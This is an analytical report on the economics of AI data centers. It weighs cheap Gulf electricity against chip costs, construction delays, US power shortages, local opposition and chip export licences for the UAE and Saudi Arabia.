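A Saudi data center on the cloud tariff would pay 4.8 cents per kWh, 2.7 cents less than the 7.5 cents that *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) assumes for the United States. An AI data center has much less reason than an aluminum smelter to move to another continent for that discount, because its chips cost far more than the electricity they use.

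### Where the money goes

Epoch AI puts the typical capital cost of a large AI data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, or $4.4 billion for 100 MW. About $3 billion of the $4.4 billion, or 68 percent, buys chips, servers and other IT equipment. The remaining $1.4 billion covers costs including land, the building, electrical and cooling equipment, and construction labor. Bank of America, cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, estimates the IT share at about 80 percent, rising to 84 percent for sites built around Nvidia's Rubin chips.

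IT equipment accounts for most of the cost of an AI data center and is priced about the same everywhere, so a cheap location can reduce only the smaller part of the bill. The Gulf states have plenty of land, but even free land would save only about 1 percent of the capital cost of a 100 MW site. Such a site needs at most about 250 acres, which would cost some $61 million at average American prices for data center land.

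Chips also lose value much faster than buildings. When Epoch AI converts purchase prices into yearly costs, including a return for investors, each dollar spent on servers and networking costs 24 cents a year, compared with 13 cents for each dollar spent on buildings. On that basis, IT equipment is about 80 percent of the yearly capital cost.

In Epoch AI's model, a typical 1 GW American site costs $8.5 million per megawatt per year. Electricity accounts for about $590,000 of that, or 7 percent, under the model's assumptions of 8.34 cents per kWh, a PUE of 1.14 and computers running at 71 percent of capacity.

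Taxes can affect a data center's costs more than electricity prices do. Epoch AI assumes no sales tax because most American states exempt data center equipment. A 6 percent sales tax on $3 billion of equipment would be $180 million, more than a 100 MW site spends on electricity in two years. The owner would owe the tax again on each new set of chips.

### A worked example for 100 MW

A data center that draws a constant 100 MW uses 876 million kWh a year. Each cent per kWh adds $8.76 million to the annual bill, which comes to about $66 million at 7.5 cents. In a model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank (the "Carnegie model"), the same site earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, so about ten days of revenue would pay for a year of electricity.

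A Gulf discount of two cents per kilowatt-hour would save $17.5 million a year, and a discount of three cents would save $26 million. That is about 1 percent of revenue at the starting rate.

The gap is just as wide for a single chip. In the model, an Nvidia GB200 rents for $10 an hour and customers use it 70 percent of the time. Revenue of $200 million a month then implies about 39,000 chips, each taking 2.6 kW of the site's power. Powering one costs 19 cents an hour at the American price. A discount of three cents per kWh would save the owner 8 cents an hour per chip, less than 1 percent of the rental price.

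Extra cooling cancels about half of the Saudi saving on electricity. For 100 MW of computers, a Saudi site with a PUE of 1.5 would pay $63 million a year at 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. An American site with the model's PUE of 1.15 would pay only about $13 million more at 7.5 cents.

The revenue figure may be too high, since it is based on the advertised hourly price of renting chips and large customers pay less. We can check it against a real contract. *AI Data Centers*, by Werlé, Hamady and colleagues (2025) of the Boston Consulting Group, reports that OpenAI agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years, using 4.5 GW. If all of that capacity ran for the whole period, 100 MW would earn $111 million a month.

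The Oracle figure is a little over half the model's starting figure, but the two may not conflict. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect rents to fall as better chips come out, and say that monthly revenue could drop into the tens of millions of dollars before the owner replaces the chips, so an average near the Oracle figure would be believable. Even at that rate, electricity at 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour costs only 5 percent of revenue, and a three-cent discount saves 2 percent.

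### The Carnegie model

The Carnegie model compares the value of the same 100 MW data center in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. For each country it estimates when the site opens, what it earns over 12 years, and what the owner pays for equipment, construction, power, staff and taxes. It then discounts future dollars to their value today. The sum is the life-cycle value, which is roughly $10 billion for the US site.

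The main assumptions are these:

- **Revenue.** A chip earns $10 an hour at first and less each year. Revenue is the same in every country.
- **Chips.** The owner replaces them every four years, and each new set is as profitable as the last.
- **Power.** The results average two cases. In one, the site waits for a grid connection. In the other, it starts on its own gas turbines or engines and connects to the grid later.
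- **Financing.** A large technology company pays from its own cash flow and discounts future income at 6 percent a year after inflation.
- **Terminal value.** After 12 years, the site is worth eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization.

The terminal value makes up a large part of the total. Every $1 billion of average yearly earnings adds $8 billion to it, which is worth about $3.5 billion today if the site takes two years to build. Those earnings also exclude the cost of replacing chips, by far the owner's largest expense. For this reason, Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise caution about the total and say the trends are more reliable than any single figure.

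The table shows how much of the $10 billion the American site would lose under various changes.

| Change | Loss in life-cycle value |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| Typical state tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Electricity price rises by half | $221 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
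| 20 percent tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60 percent of it | $172 million |
| Price of on-site gas turbines doubles | $168 million |
| Owner can no longer deduct equipment costs upfront | $61 million |
| Extra cooling, compared with a cool climate such as Finland's | $60 million |

Doubling the electricity price adds 7.5 cents per kWh and costs $441 million, so one cent per kWh over the life of the site is worth about $59 million. Each month of a short delay costs about the same. A Gulf discount of two or three cents is therefore worth $118 million to $176 million, or between 1 and 2 percent of the site's value, and a delay of two or three months would cancel it.

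Time to power varies widely between countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it takes 22 months to go from project approval to the first running chips in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. They rank the UAE first by life-cycle value, 3.5 percent above the United States, and Germany last. That ranking assumes peacetime. In their scenarios for the war with Iran, the UAE falls behind the United States.

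### Why a delay costs more than expensive power

Much of the cost of a delay comes from discounting. If the data center opens a year late, all its future profits arrive a year later. At a 6 percent discount rate, a project worth $10 billion next year is worth $9.43 billion today, so the delay costs about $570 million. The full model gives $543 million.

The cost of a delay depends on how profitable the data center is, while the electricity bill depends only on its power use and the price of power. Under these assumptions, AI data centers are extremely profitable, so waiting is expensive compared with electricity. A Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that anyone with power to plug chips into would find customers "whatever the power costs".

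A real delay could cost more, because the calculation assumes that the owner also buys the chips later. That is usually true today, since chips arrive near the end of construction. Chips and servers for 100 MW cost about $3 billion. If they last four years, an owner who has already taken delivery loses $750 million of their value for each year they sit in a warehouse, which is more than the cost of 11 years of electricity at 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

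Another reason for AI developers to hurry is that a company that gets its computing earlier can train a better model earlier, win customers with it, and use it to help build the next one. This advantage is hard to value in dollars, but it probably explains some of the prices developers have been willing to pay for speed.

### How solid is the UAE's lead?

The ranking is sensitive to how long projects take. The United States would overtake the UAE if American projects took nine months less, but would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India, if they took a year longer. The UAE would fall to fourth if Emirati projects took 18 months longer.

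At $59 million a month, the UAE's two months of extra speed are worth about 1.2 percent of the site's value, so the other 2.3 points of its lead must come mainly from something else. Lower taxes are a plausible source because they are worth most when profits are high, but the published results don't break the lead down. These figures are approximate because the model discounts cash flows by the year, so a delay that pushes a chip purchase into the next year can look cheaper than it is. This is why the first six months of delay cost $353 million and the next six only $190 million.

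The estimates of time to power are also uncertain. The US estimate is based on about 20 large projects tracked by Epoch AI. Those with their own power plants took an average of 13 months to start running, and those on the grid took 25. The authors cautiously raised these figures to 18 and 30 months. The Emirati estimate relies heavily on Stargate UAE, which had not opened when they published. If its first 200 MW starts this month as planned, it will have taken about 19 months from the announcement, despite the war.

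That would be fast, but some American sites have matched or beaten it. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, started its first phase in 13 to 16 months, depending on which start date is used. In Indiana, Amazon and Anthropic had nearly 500 MW running within 18 months. A company that can get such a site has no reason to go to Abu Dhabi to save time. The UAE's speed advantage is over the typical American project, and it would grow if good American sites became harder to find.

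The assumption that revenue is equal in every country is questionable. A 5 percent rise in revenue adds 8.5 percent to the site's value, so a 2 percent difference in revenue would cancel the UAE's lead. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared cloud prices in January 2026 and found that most of the countries were within 10 percent of each other, with South Korea higher. If customers wanted even a small discount for computing in Abu Dhabi, because of the distance or the risk, the United States would come first.

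#### From 100 MW to a gigawatt

The largest data centers in mid-2024 had a power capacity of 100 MW. By March 2026 the largest had reached about 1 GW, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every ten months. Stargate UAE's planned 1 GW is ten times the capacity of the modeled 100 MW site, and the full campus would have fifty times that site's capacity.

Most costs grow in proportion to the number of chips, so the comparison between chip and electricity costs also holds for a one-gigawatt site. A discount of three cents per kilowatt-hour would save about $260 million a year on a site that costs $44 billion. Larger sites can also spread the cost of land, grid connections and cooling over more computers, according to IFC, the World Bank's private investment arm.

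Larger data centers may take longer to get power. A developer can often find 100 MW of spare grid capacity, or install enough small gas engines to do without it. Both are much harder for a gigawatt. In the UAE, officials can direct state-owned utilities to prioritize an AI campus, while a developer in the US may have to deal with several utilities, regulators and landowners. The model could therefore understate the UAE's advantage for the very large sites that OpenAI and its competitors want.

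#### Saudi Arabia

The model doesn't include Saudi Arabia, so its results for the UAE can't settle the case for Humain. Alshehri and colleagues use their own model to estimate the lifetime cost of each unit of computing in the kingdom. They conclude that Saudi data centers can compete on cost even with a PUE of 1.5. But they find that the electricity price matters less than how efficient the chips are and how much of the time they are in use. A unit of computing costs almost seven times as much when the chips are in use 10 percent of the time as when they are in use 80 percent of the time. With a PUE of 1.7, doubling the electricity price raises the cost by at least 10 percent.

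Even this overstates how much electricity matters for a modern AI site. Alshehri and colleagues assume a capital cost of $10,000 per kilowatt, less than a quarter of Epoch AI's $44,000. With their inputs, electricity makes up about 18 percent of the yearly cost. With Epoch AI's capital cost and the same spending on power and upkeep, the share drops to about 7 percent, the same as in Epoch AI's American model.

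Humain would gain more from opening on time and having customers ready than from cheaper electricity. A three-month delay would cost it more than it saves from the Saudi discount of 2.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. After allowing for the extra cooling, the savings would cover about six weeks of delay.

### Other estimates of the Gulf's advantage

*Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, a paper from the research organization GovAI, also compares the cost of a 100 MW data center in the United States and the UAE. It finds similar totals, because energy is cheaper in the United States and construction is cheaper in the UAE. The paper describes its estimates as provisional, since public data were sparse and the UAE had no data center of that size at the time. It doesn't compare how long very large sites wait for a grid connection, and shorter waits may be the UAE's main advantage.

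GovAI's finding that energy is cheaper in the US than in the UAE is surprising, because the UAE advertises its low-cost power. But gas power costs only slightly less in the Gulf than in Texas, and the Gulf's extra cooling needs could cancel out the difference. If GovAI is right, American companies are going to the UAE for reasons other than cheap energy. GovAI suggests subsidies, the business an investment might bring, expectations of lower costs later, or insurance against delays in the US.

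Werlé and colleagues at BCG are more optimistic about the region. They cite power tariffs among the lowest in the world, lower taxes, faster permits, and leasing costs up to 50 percent below the global average. BCG has an office in the Middle East and an interest in the industry's growth there, but the leasing claim deserves attention. At Epoch AI's rate, the buildings and other non-IT parts of a 100 MW site cost about $180 million a year. Halving that would save about $90 million a year, more than free electricity would. But rents in Texas may already be below the global average.

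#### Cheap money

In *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (May 2025), Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, argued that the Gulf's capital may be worth more than its gas. They wrote that Gulf investors have a much lower cost of capital than American cloud companies, whose finance chiefs are wary of speculative projects.

A 100 MW site costs $4.4 billion, so an investor who accepts a return one percentage point lower gives up about $44 million in the first year. If all of that went to the tenant, it would save the tenant as much as cutting the electricity price by five cents per kilowatt-hour. The Carnegie model leaves this out because it assumes that an American company pays for its own site. At Stargate UAE, G42 probably owns the chips, so its willingness to accept a low return could reduce what OpenAI pays.

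It is less clear how much of any saving reaches the tenant. McKinsey compared colocation data centers, whose owners rent space and power to companies that bring their own chips, and found that rents vary less between countries than costs do. Owners in low-cost countries evidently keep some of the difference. Cheap capital, like cheap gas, also has an opportunity cost, because a sovereign fund that accepts a low return on a data center gives up a higher one elsewhere.

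### When the electricity price would matter more

The price of power matters more as computing becomes less profitable. If the life-cycle value of the American site fell from $10 billion to $7.8 billion, a one-year delay would cost about $440 million, the same as doubling the electricity price. A 13 percent fall in revenue would be enough to lower the site's value that far, if losses in revenue reduce it as steeply as gains raise it. Revenue would have to fall by about 40 percent for a three-cent discount to offset a year's delay. A glut of chips or a slowdown in demand for AI could cause a fall that large.

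Longer chip life would also raise electricity's share of the total cost, because the owner could spread the purchase price over more years. In Epoch AI's model of a 1 GW site, the total cost is about $13 billion a year if IT equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. The electricity bill is the same in both cases, so its share rises from 4.5 to more than 8 percent.

Old chips also benefit most from cheap electricity. The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. After four years, a new chip does almost four times as much computing with the same electricity, so the rent on an old one has to fall. Once the owner has paid for a chip, it makes sense to keep running it as long as the rent covers electricity and upkeep. If the GB200's rent fell to 50 cents an hour, more than a third of that would go to its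 19 cents of electricity, and a three-cent discount could make the difference between running the chip and shutting it off.

Cheap Gulf power could therefore suit inference on older chips better than training on the newest ones, if the site has spare power. Where power is scarce, the owner would do better to use it for new chips instead of old ones.

If the contract makes the landlord pay for power, the landlord should care more about the electricity price than the tenant does. At Epoch AI's American prices, electricity is about a quarter of the yearly cost for a landlord who doesn't buy the chips. A difference of a few cents per kWh could determine whether the landlord makes a profit, while barely affecting an AI developer's choice of country.

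## Will power shortages push American AI computing abroad?

An AI developer that can get power quickly in Texas or Indiana has little reason to go to Abu Dhabi, where cheaper electricity would save it only a percent or two. The case for moving abroad depends on American power running short. It has four steps:

1. AI companies want more power than American utilities and developers can connect in time.
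2. Chips, or orders for chips, then have to wait for electricity.
3. Waiting costs so much that companies build wherever power is ready.
4. The Gulf states have power ready, or can build it faster than other countries.

People use this argument to support three different predictions: that American companies will serve some of their users from data centers abroad, that they will train their most advanced models there, and that Gulf data centers will replace American ones. The evidence for the first is much better than for the other two.

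### Who makes the argument

The argument predates the Gulf campuses. In 2024 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, concluded that unless the United States built power plants faster, most AI training might have to take place abroad, even if the country reserved most of its AI power for training. According to Transformer, an AI news site, IFP expected AI data centers worldwide to need another 130 GW by 2030, while American power capacity grew by only 30 GW. This compares global demand with American supply, so it shows a shortage only if the United States wants to host much of the world's AI.

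Konstantin Pilz, a researcher who had blamed an American "power crunch" for the first Gulf deals, wrote *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* with two colleagues for the research institute RAND in January 2025. They projected that AI data centers worldwide would need 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030 if the chip supply kept growing exponentially. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) repeats these figures. A single training site could need 1 GW by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030, according to the passage quoted in TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*. RAND warned that if the United States failed to find the power, American companies might have to move AI infrastructure abroad, which could weaken the US lead and make theft easier.

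Researchers at RAND and IFP presented relocation as a danger. They wanted Washington to approve power plants and power lines faster, and a large forecast helped their case, but neither organization sells computing or gas.

The companies have more at stake. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly discussed building in the UAE in 2024 and turned to American sites after officials in Washington objected. Phillips-Robins and colleagues quote Microsoft's Satya Nadella as saying that power is his company's biggest problem and that it may have chips in stock that it can't plug in. He did not say that Microsoft would leave, though it has invested $1.5 billion in G42. Any AI company asking an American state for a faster permit benefits from having somewhere else to go. Nvidia and other chipmakers also gain from foreign sites if a lack of power is limiting their sales at home.

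The US government has relied less on the power shortage as an argument for building abroad. When the Commerce Department presented the Emirati campus in May 2025, it emphasized the users American cloud companies could reach from there. The administration promises abundant American energy, so it probably does not want to draw attention to a shortage.

ADNOC, the Emirati state oil company, sells the gas that would power a campus in Abu Dhabi. It published *Energy-AI Nexus* after a meeting of energy, technology and government leaders in June 2025. *Energy-AI Nexus* described American energy construction as struggling to keep up with data centers. On November 5, 2026, two days after the US midterm elections, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan asked in a headline whether AI investment was now looking for new destinations.

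Jesse Marks made the fullest recent version of the case in September 2026 in *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, published by the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington. He argued that public opposition and a constrained grid are pushing Silicon Valley to explore building data centers abroad. He considered data centers in space or under the sea unlikely to supply enough capacity soon, so he focused on which country would get the business.

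### How short of power is the United States?

The American grid has about 1,250 GW of generating capacity but grew slowly for two decades. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the country added the equivalent of only about 50 GW of round-the-clock capacity between 2000 and 2023. Most of the delay in adding capacity now comes from paperwork, power lines and equipment.

Before a new power plant can connect to the grid, its developer must apply to the grid operator, and engineers study how the plant would affect the rest of the network. In 2024 the median large project waited 30 months for approval and another 35 months to start operating. That second wait was 11 months for projects finished in 2007. Data centers wait in separate queues as customers, usually for one to three years. The wait is three years in California and up to seven in Northern Virginia, where many of the country's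 data centers already are.

High-voltage lines take even longer. The TransWest Express line, which is meant to carry 3 GW of wind power from Wyoming to the Southwest, took more than 15 years from proposal to groundbreaking, according to *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025). China built a longer line with more than twice the capacity in under three years.

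Utilities also wait for transformers, which change the voltage between long-distance lines and customers. Large ones take more than two years to arrive on average, and sometimes five, up from about one year before the pandemic. Imports met 71 percent of American demand for them in 2023, according to AGSI. New White House restrictions on foreign grid equipment could lengthen the wait, even though the government wants AI data centers built at home.

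The shortage is real, but some forecasts of its size look too high. RAND's projection of 327 GW for AI by 2030 is about three times the just over 100 GW that Epoch AI now considers likely. The International Energy Agency expects all the world's data centers, including those not used for AI, to use 945 TWh in 2030, an average of 108 GW. It also estimates that grid constraints could delay around 20 percent of planned data center projects, which would hurt but would leave most of the buildout on schedule.

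RAND underestimated how quickly single sites would grow. It expected training to need 1 GW in one place by 2028, but the largest data centers reached about that size in March 2026. American developers did this despite the reported limits of the US grid.

### Working around the grid

Developers did this partly with behind-the-meter power, usually gas turbines or engines that they run until the grid connection is ready. The equipment takes one to two years to buy and install, and it can let a data center open a year or more earlier.

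OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, got some of its initial power from gas turbines and started a first phase of 147 MW after 13 months. Elon Musk's Colossus data center in Tennessee has used about 460 MW of turbines, and Meta plans 400 MW of generation on its land in Ohio. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that without such plants, American projects would take about as long as those in Germany, the slowest country in their comparison.

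On-site gas power has limits. Large turbines now take two to three years or more to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, is sold out through 2028. Smaller machines arrive sooner, but their supply is tightening too. On-site power usually costs more than grid electricity because the owner needs spare turbines or batteries in case a turbine fails. It works well for a few hundred megawatts, but few contractors have experience with projects of several gigawatts. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* finds weak points in the supply of electrical equipment for both grid and on-site power, so leaving the grid doesn't entirely avoid the equipment shortage.

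American data centers can also connect to the grid sooner by agreeing to use less power or switch to their own generators when power is short, an arrangement the MEES analysis proposed for the Gulf.

#### RAND's estimate of what reforms could free

In June 2026, RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* estimated how much capacity such measures could add by 2030. The researchers started with 66 barriers, kept the 17 that the federal government could help remove in time, and sorted them into four groups.

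| Reform | How it would work | Capacity by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits | Shared environmental reviews; energy sites on federal land | 16–54 GW |
| Better rules for connecting plants | New plants use spare room on existing connections | 65–130 GW |
| Fuller use of existing lines | Sensors and software let operators send more power safely | 0–7 GW or more |
| Backup power and flexible demand | Large users switch to their own generators in emergencies | 11–106 GW |
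| **Total** | | **92–297 GW** |

Changing the connection rules could add the most power. A solar farm, for example, doesn't use its grid connection at night, so a battery or gas plant next to it could use the same connection without going through the full queue. RAND (2025) earlier estimated that giving priority to the most dependable projects could add 64 GW, close to the bottom of the new range for connections.

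Forecasts suggest that data centers will need much less power than this. S&P Global expects American consumption of grid electricity to rise 17 percent between 2025 and 2030, which is about 730 TWh when applied to the 4,300 TWh the country generated in 2023. If data centers account for nearly half of the increase, as the IEA expects, they will need roughly 40 GW of additional constant power, less than half of even RAND's low estimate.

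The shortage could still continue. The estimate assumes that policymakers act quickly and together, and households and factories would take some of the new capacity. RAND's total simply adds up the four ranges, although the researchers say that each reform works better alongside the others. For example, faster permits for a power plant do little good if the plant then waits five years for a grid connection. Much of the high estimate comes from backup generators, which can help in an emergency but can't supply a new campus all year.

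But RAND's findings weaken the claim that the United States has run out of physical options for powering AI. The country has enough gas, land and existing connections to power far more AI than it does now. Whether it uses them is largely a political decision, and political sentiment turned against data centers in 2026.

### Voters turn against data centers

The share of Americans who oppose a data center in their own area rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months, according to an Annenberg survey in June and July 2026 that AGSI cites. Most Democrats and most Republicans were opposed. Gioino (2026) reported in *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it* that rising power prices were the most common reason.

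State legislatures used to compete for data centers. Bernard (2026) reports in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* that incentives featured in about a third of the data center bills reviewed by the summer of 2025, but in only 11 percent of the bills for the 2026 sessions. Bernard tracks the bills for an environmental group that campaigns on the issue, but the shift is large enough that a different way of counting would probably show it too.

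New York announced a one-year statewide moratorium on new data centers in July 2026. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reported that industry advocates feared Democrats elsewhere would follow. Other governors hesitated at first, but *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. Some governments now restrict data centers before anyone has proposed one, which *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) called a new phase.

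Texas matters most because about a quarter of the country's planned AI construction is there. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) compared 22 places where developers might find power for large AI data centers, and two of its top three were in Texas.

Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a longtime supporter of the industry, paused new grid connections for data centers in August. In September he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers until they completed audits of their power and water use, according to *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). The agency also issues air permits for gas turbines, so the order probably also blocks the main alternative to a grid connection. Abbott then lost to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised an immediate moratorium on new permits until the legislature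 passes laws to protect households from higher bills.

The legislature meets for 140 days starting in January 2027. If it passes those laws by the end of May, a project that needed a permit in September will have lost about eight months. If it doesn't, developers will have to wait for the next regular session in 2029, hope for a special session, or go to another state.

Democrats also won governorships from Republicans elsewhere. The states that changed hands have 37 percent of planned American data center capacity, according to *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (Jassem, 2026). The new governors may not impose moratoriums, so that figure is an upper limit on the capacity at risk.

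Voters in about 40 places also decided on local measures, and nearly all the restrictions passed. At least 17 were outright bans on large data centers, according to *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). Others only set conditions. Perry, Ohio, for example, will require the largest developers to post financial guarantees to get tax breaks. In Hubbard, Ohio, 76 percent voted for a ban, and the mayor has since said that a proposed 300 MW project will not go ahead. The project would have had more capacity than Stargate UAE is due to open this month.

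The developer in Hubbard can still try another American town, and OpenAI's response to the elections suggests that it expects to keep building in the United States. On November 5 it promised to pay for the electricity and grid equipment of the campuses it owns and operates. It also promised to post guarantees before major spending begins, so that other customers don't pay if it cancels a project. OpenAI told Gioino that it had been working on the pledge for months. The company's recent documents also call data centers "compute campuses" (Combs 2026, *OpenAI promises to listen to communities on data centres after election result*).

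OpenAI can afford to keep its promise. Humain's grid connections in Saudi Arabia cost less than 1 percent of the cost of a finished AI data center, so OpenAI could pay several times as much per megawatt and still choose the same country. But the pledge doesn't cover campuses that other companies own, and OpenAI rents a lot of capacity from Oracle. Money also won't satisfy people who object to the water use, the noise or AI itself.

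Rike and Buchanan expect little effect in 2027, when a large amount of capacity already in progress will open, but they are much less certain about 2028 and after. This timing suits the Gulf states, because the later phases of their campuses would open when the US might lack projects that were refused permits today.

### Where companies have built since May 2025

If power shortages were already pushing AI computing to the Gulf, the effect should be visible in which sites have opened since the Emirati campus was announced in May 2025. The table compares three large American sites with the main Gulf projects.

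| Site | Capacity running | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas (OpenAI) | more than 200 MW | December 2025 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon and Anthropic) | nearly 500 MW | within 18 months of starting |
| Memphis area (SpaceXAI, two data centers) | about 1,000 MW | July 2026 |
| Stargate UAE | none confirmed; 200 MW due | December 2026 |
| Riyadh and Dammam (Humain) | unclear; 200 MW planned | due mid-2026 |

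The estimate for SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, comes from Bickerton. Some of the Memphis capacity, and perhaps some in Indiana, was already running in May 2025, so the American total of 1,700 MW overstates what these three sites added. But the total covers only those sites, and the United States already had nearly three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing.

The table omits smaller Gulf data centers, but including them could not change the result much. All data centers in the UAE total 476 MW. Even if every one had opened since May 2025 and ran only AI, the Indiana site alone would match their combined capacity.

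This comparison shows that the American power shortage has not yet sent much computing to the Gulf. The companies that complained about the shortage mostly found power in the United States, often by burning gas on site. We can't use this comparison to predict what will happen in 2028, because data centers that opened in 2025 and 2026 got their power and permits earlier.

### How much could the Gulf take?

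Kalra and colleagues point out that Gulf governments can tell utilities to put AI campuses first and can also pay for projects that no private investor would support. Forecasts based on markets may therefore underestimate what these governments can build.

Kalra and colleagues use Neom, the Saudi desert development, as their example, but it also shows the weakness of the approach. A determined government can get a project approved in weeks, but the project may still open late. The Saudi government kept spending on Neom after private investors held back, but costs rose toward $1 trillion and the builders scaled back parts of the plan. Neom's data center at Oxagon is also far behind its original schedule.

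Gulf power plants also need some of the same equipment that American developers are waiting for. A gas plant in Abu Dhabi and a data center in Texas may order turbines from the same manufacturer, and a factory that has sold out through 2028 can't fill new orders from either before 2029. A Gulf state that ordered early may already have a place in the queue, but new orders for a 5 GW campus would go to the back. Solar panels and batteries are easier to get because the UAE can buy them from China without the restrictions that apply to the American grid.

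The Gulf's power systems are also small. The six states of the Gulf Cooperation Council generated just over 800 TWh in 2023, and American consumption may grow by nearly that much by 2030. At full power, the whole Emirati campus would use about 44 TWh a year, roughly one eighth of the expected growth in American data center demand. That would help a company short of power, but the Gulf could not absorb most of the American buildout even if every planned campus opened.

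Companies that leave could also go to Finland, Canada or India, which rank just below the United States in the Carnegie model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues favor spreading data centers among democracies, and argue that Gulf sites do little for users in East Asia or for countries that require companies to keep data at home. Their preference affects which risks they emphasize, though it doesn't make their ranking wrong.

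### Which computing would move?

#### Serving users

American companies will almost certainly run some inference in the Gulf, and OpenAI already does in the UAE. This doesn't show that power shortages are pushing them abroad, because they would have other reasons to go even with ample electricity at home. Cloud companies have built data centers around the world for two decades because customers wanted shorter delays and some governments require companies to process certain data inside the country.

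A power shortage could increase the amount of computing that moves abroad. A company with too little American power for all its work can send routine requests overseas and keep training at home.

#### Training the most advanced models

American companies would move frontier training abroad only if they could not find enough power at home and were willing to accept the security risk of developing their best models overseas. The first gigawatt-scale sites were in the United States, so the shortage has not forced any company to leave so far.

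The largest training sites may also become too large for the Gulf. If the power capacity of the largest data center keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach 8 GW in late 2028, earlier than RAND projected. That is more than the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, and it would use about 40 percent of the UAE's current electricity. Growth may well slow before then, and developers can link several sites to train one model. But linking would also help the United States, where a company could combine several one-gigawatt sites.

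Training could still move abroad for reasons other than power. A Gulf fund might pay for a cluster that American investors would not, or a developer that already has many chips there for inference might use them for training when inference demand is low. IFP forecast in 2024 that most training might leave the United States. That now looks unlikely for the next few years, but long moratoria in Texas and several other large states would make it more plausible.

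### Would Gulf data centers replace American ones?

The answer depends on whether chips or power is scarcer, because a company can run only as many chips as it can both buy and power.

The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing this year, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. That would pay for roughly 15 GW at Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt. If the companies get chips for 15 GW but American sites can power only 13 GW, a new 1 GW site in Abu Dhabi would run chips that would otherwise sit idle, and the United States would lose no computing capacity. If American sites can power 16 GW, the Abu Dhabi site would use chips that could have run in the United States. American capacity would then fall from 15 to 14 GW, while the total would stay the same.

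Nadella's comment that he has chips he can't plug in is the best evidence that power is scarcer than chips. But one company's shortage doesn't prove a national one, because a competitor may have a powered building and be waiting for chips. A company that lacks power can often postpone its chip order instead of storing chips it can't use. The manufacturer then sells the chips to someone else, and the United States loses the computing only if that buyer is abroad, like G42.

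It is hard to tell from outside whether chips or power are in shorter supply. Few companies publish how many unused chips they have, and the balance can change within a year as new factories and power plants open. In the UAE, both chips and power have caused delays, according to Paul Bloch of the storage company DDN. If only power were short, a country with power to offer should have had no trouble getting chips, although export licences may explain part of the wait.

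For now, the amounts are small. Companies and governments will spend almost $1 trillion on data centers worldwide this year, enough to pay for about 23 GW at the same price. Stargate UAE's first 200 MW is less than 1 percent of that, so even if all its chips were diverted from American data centers, the effect on the United States would be slight. The full 5 GW would equal more than a fifth of this year's global construction, and diverting that much would matter if chips were short.

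Gulf campuses could also affect how much gets built in the United States. The UAE's promised investment in American sites would help if developers lacked money, but not if they lacked permits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that spreading construction across several countries could calm opposition at home. Critics, however, fear that companies able to build abroad will stop pressing for American power lines, and that fewer sites will be ready when the next chips arrive.

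## Export licences and the bargains behind the chips

The UAE can approve a power plant for an AI campus by itself, but it needs the US government's permission to fill that campus with the best chips. Most of those chips are made in Taiwan, but American companies design them, and the US government claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. Nvidia therefore needs US approval to ship one from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi. Without approved chips, a Gulf campus would sit empty even if it had a gigawatt of power.

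Since 2023, US permission to export AI chips has gone from almost unobtainable to automatic for a short list of organizations in the UAE. Saudi Arabia still needs a licence for each purchase.

### How a licence works

The seller, such as Nvidia or a server maker like Dell, usually applies for the export licence, though a cloud company equipping its own foreign data center may apply instead. The application goes to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. It lists the chips, the quantity, the company that will receive them, everyone who will use them, and the purpose. BIS passes it to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which normally have 30 days to recommend approval, refusal or conditions. If the departments disagree, the case moves up through committees of more senior officials and can end with the president.

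A licence can limit how many chips go to a site and who may use them. It can also require guards, cybersecurity measures, regular reports and access for American inspectors. These conditions still bind the owner after delivery.

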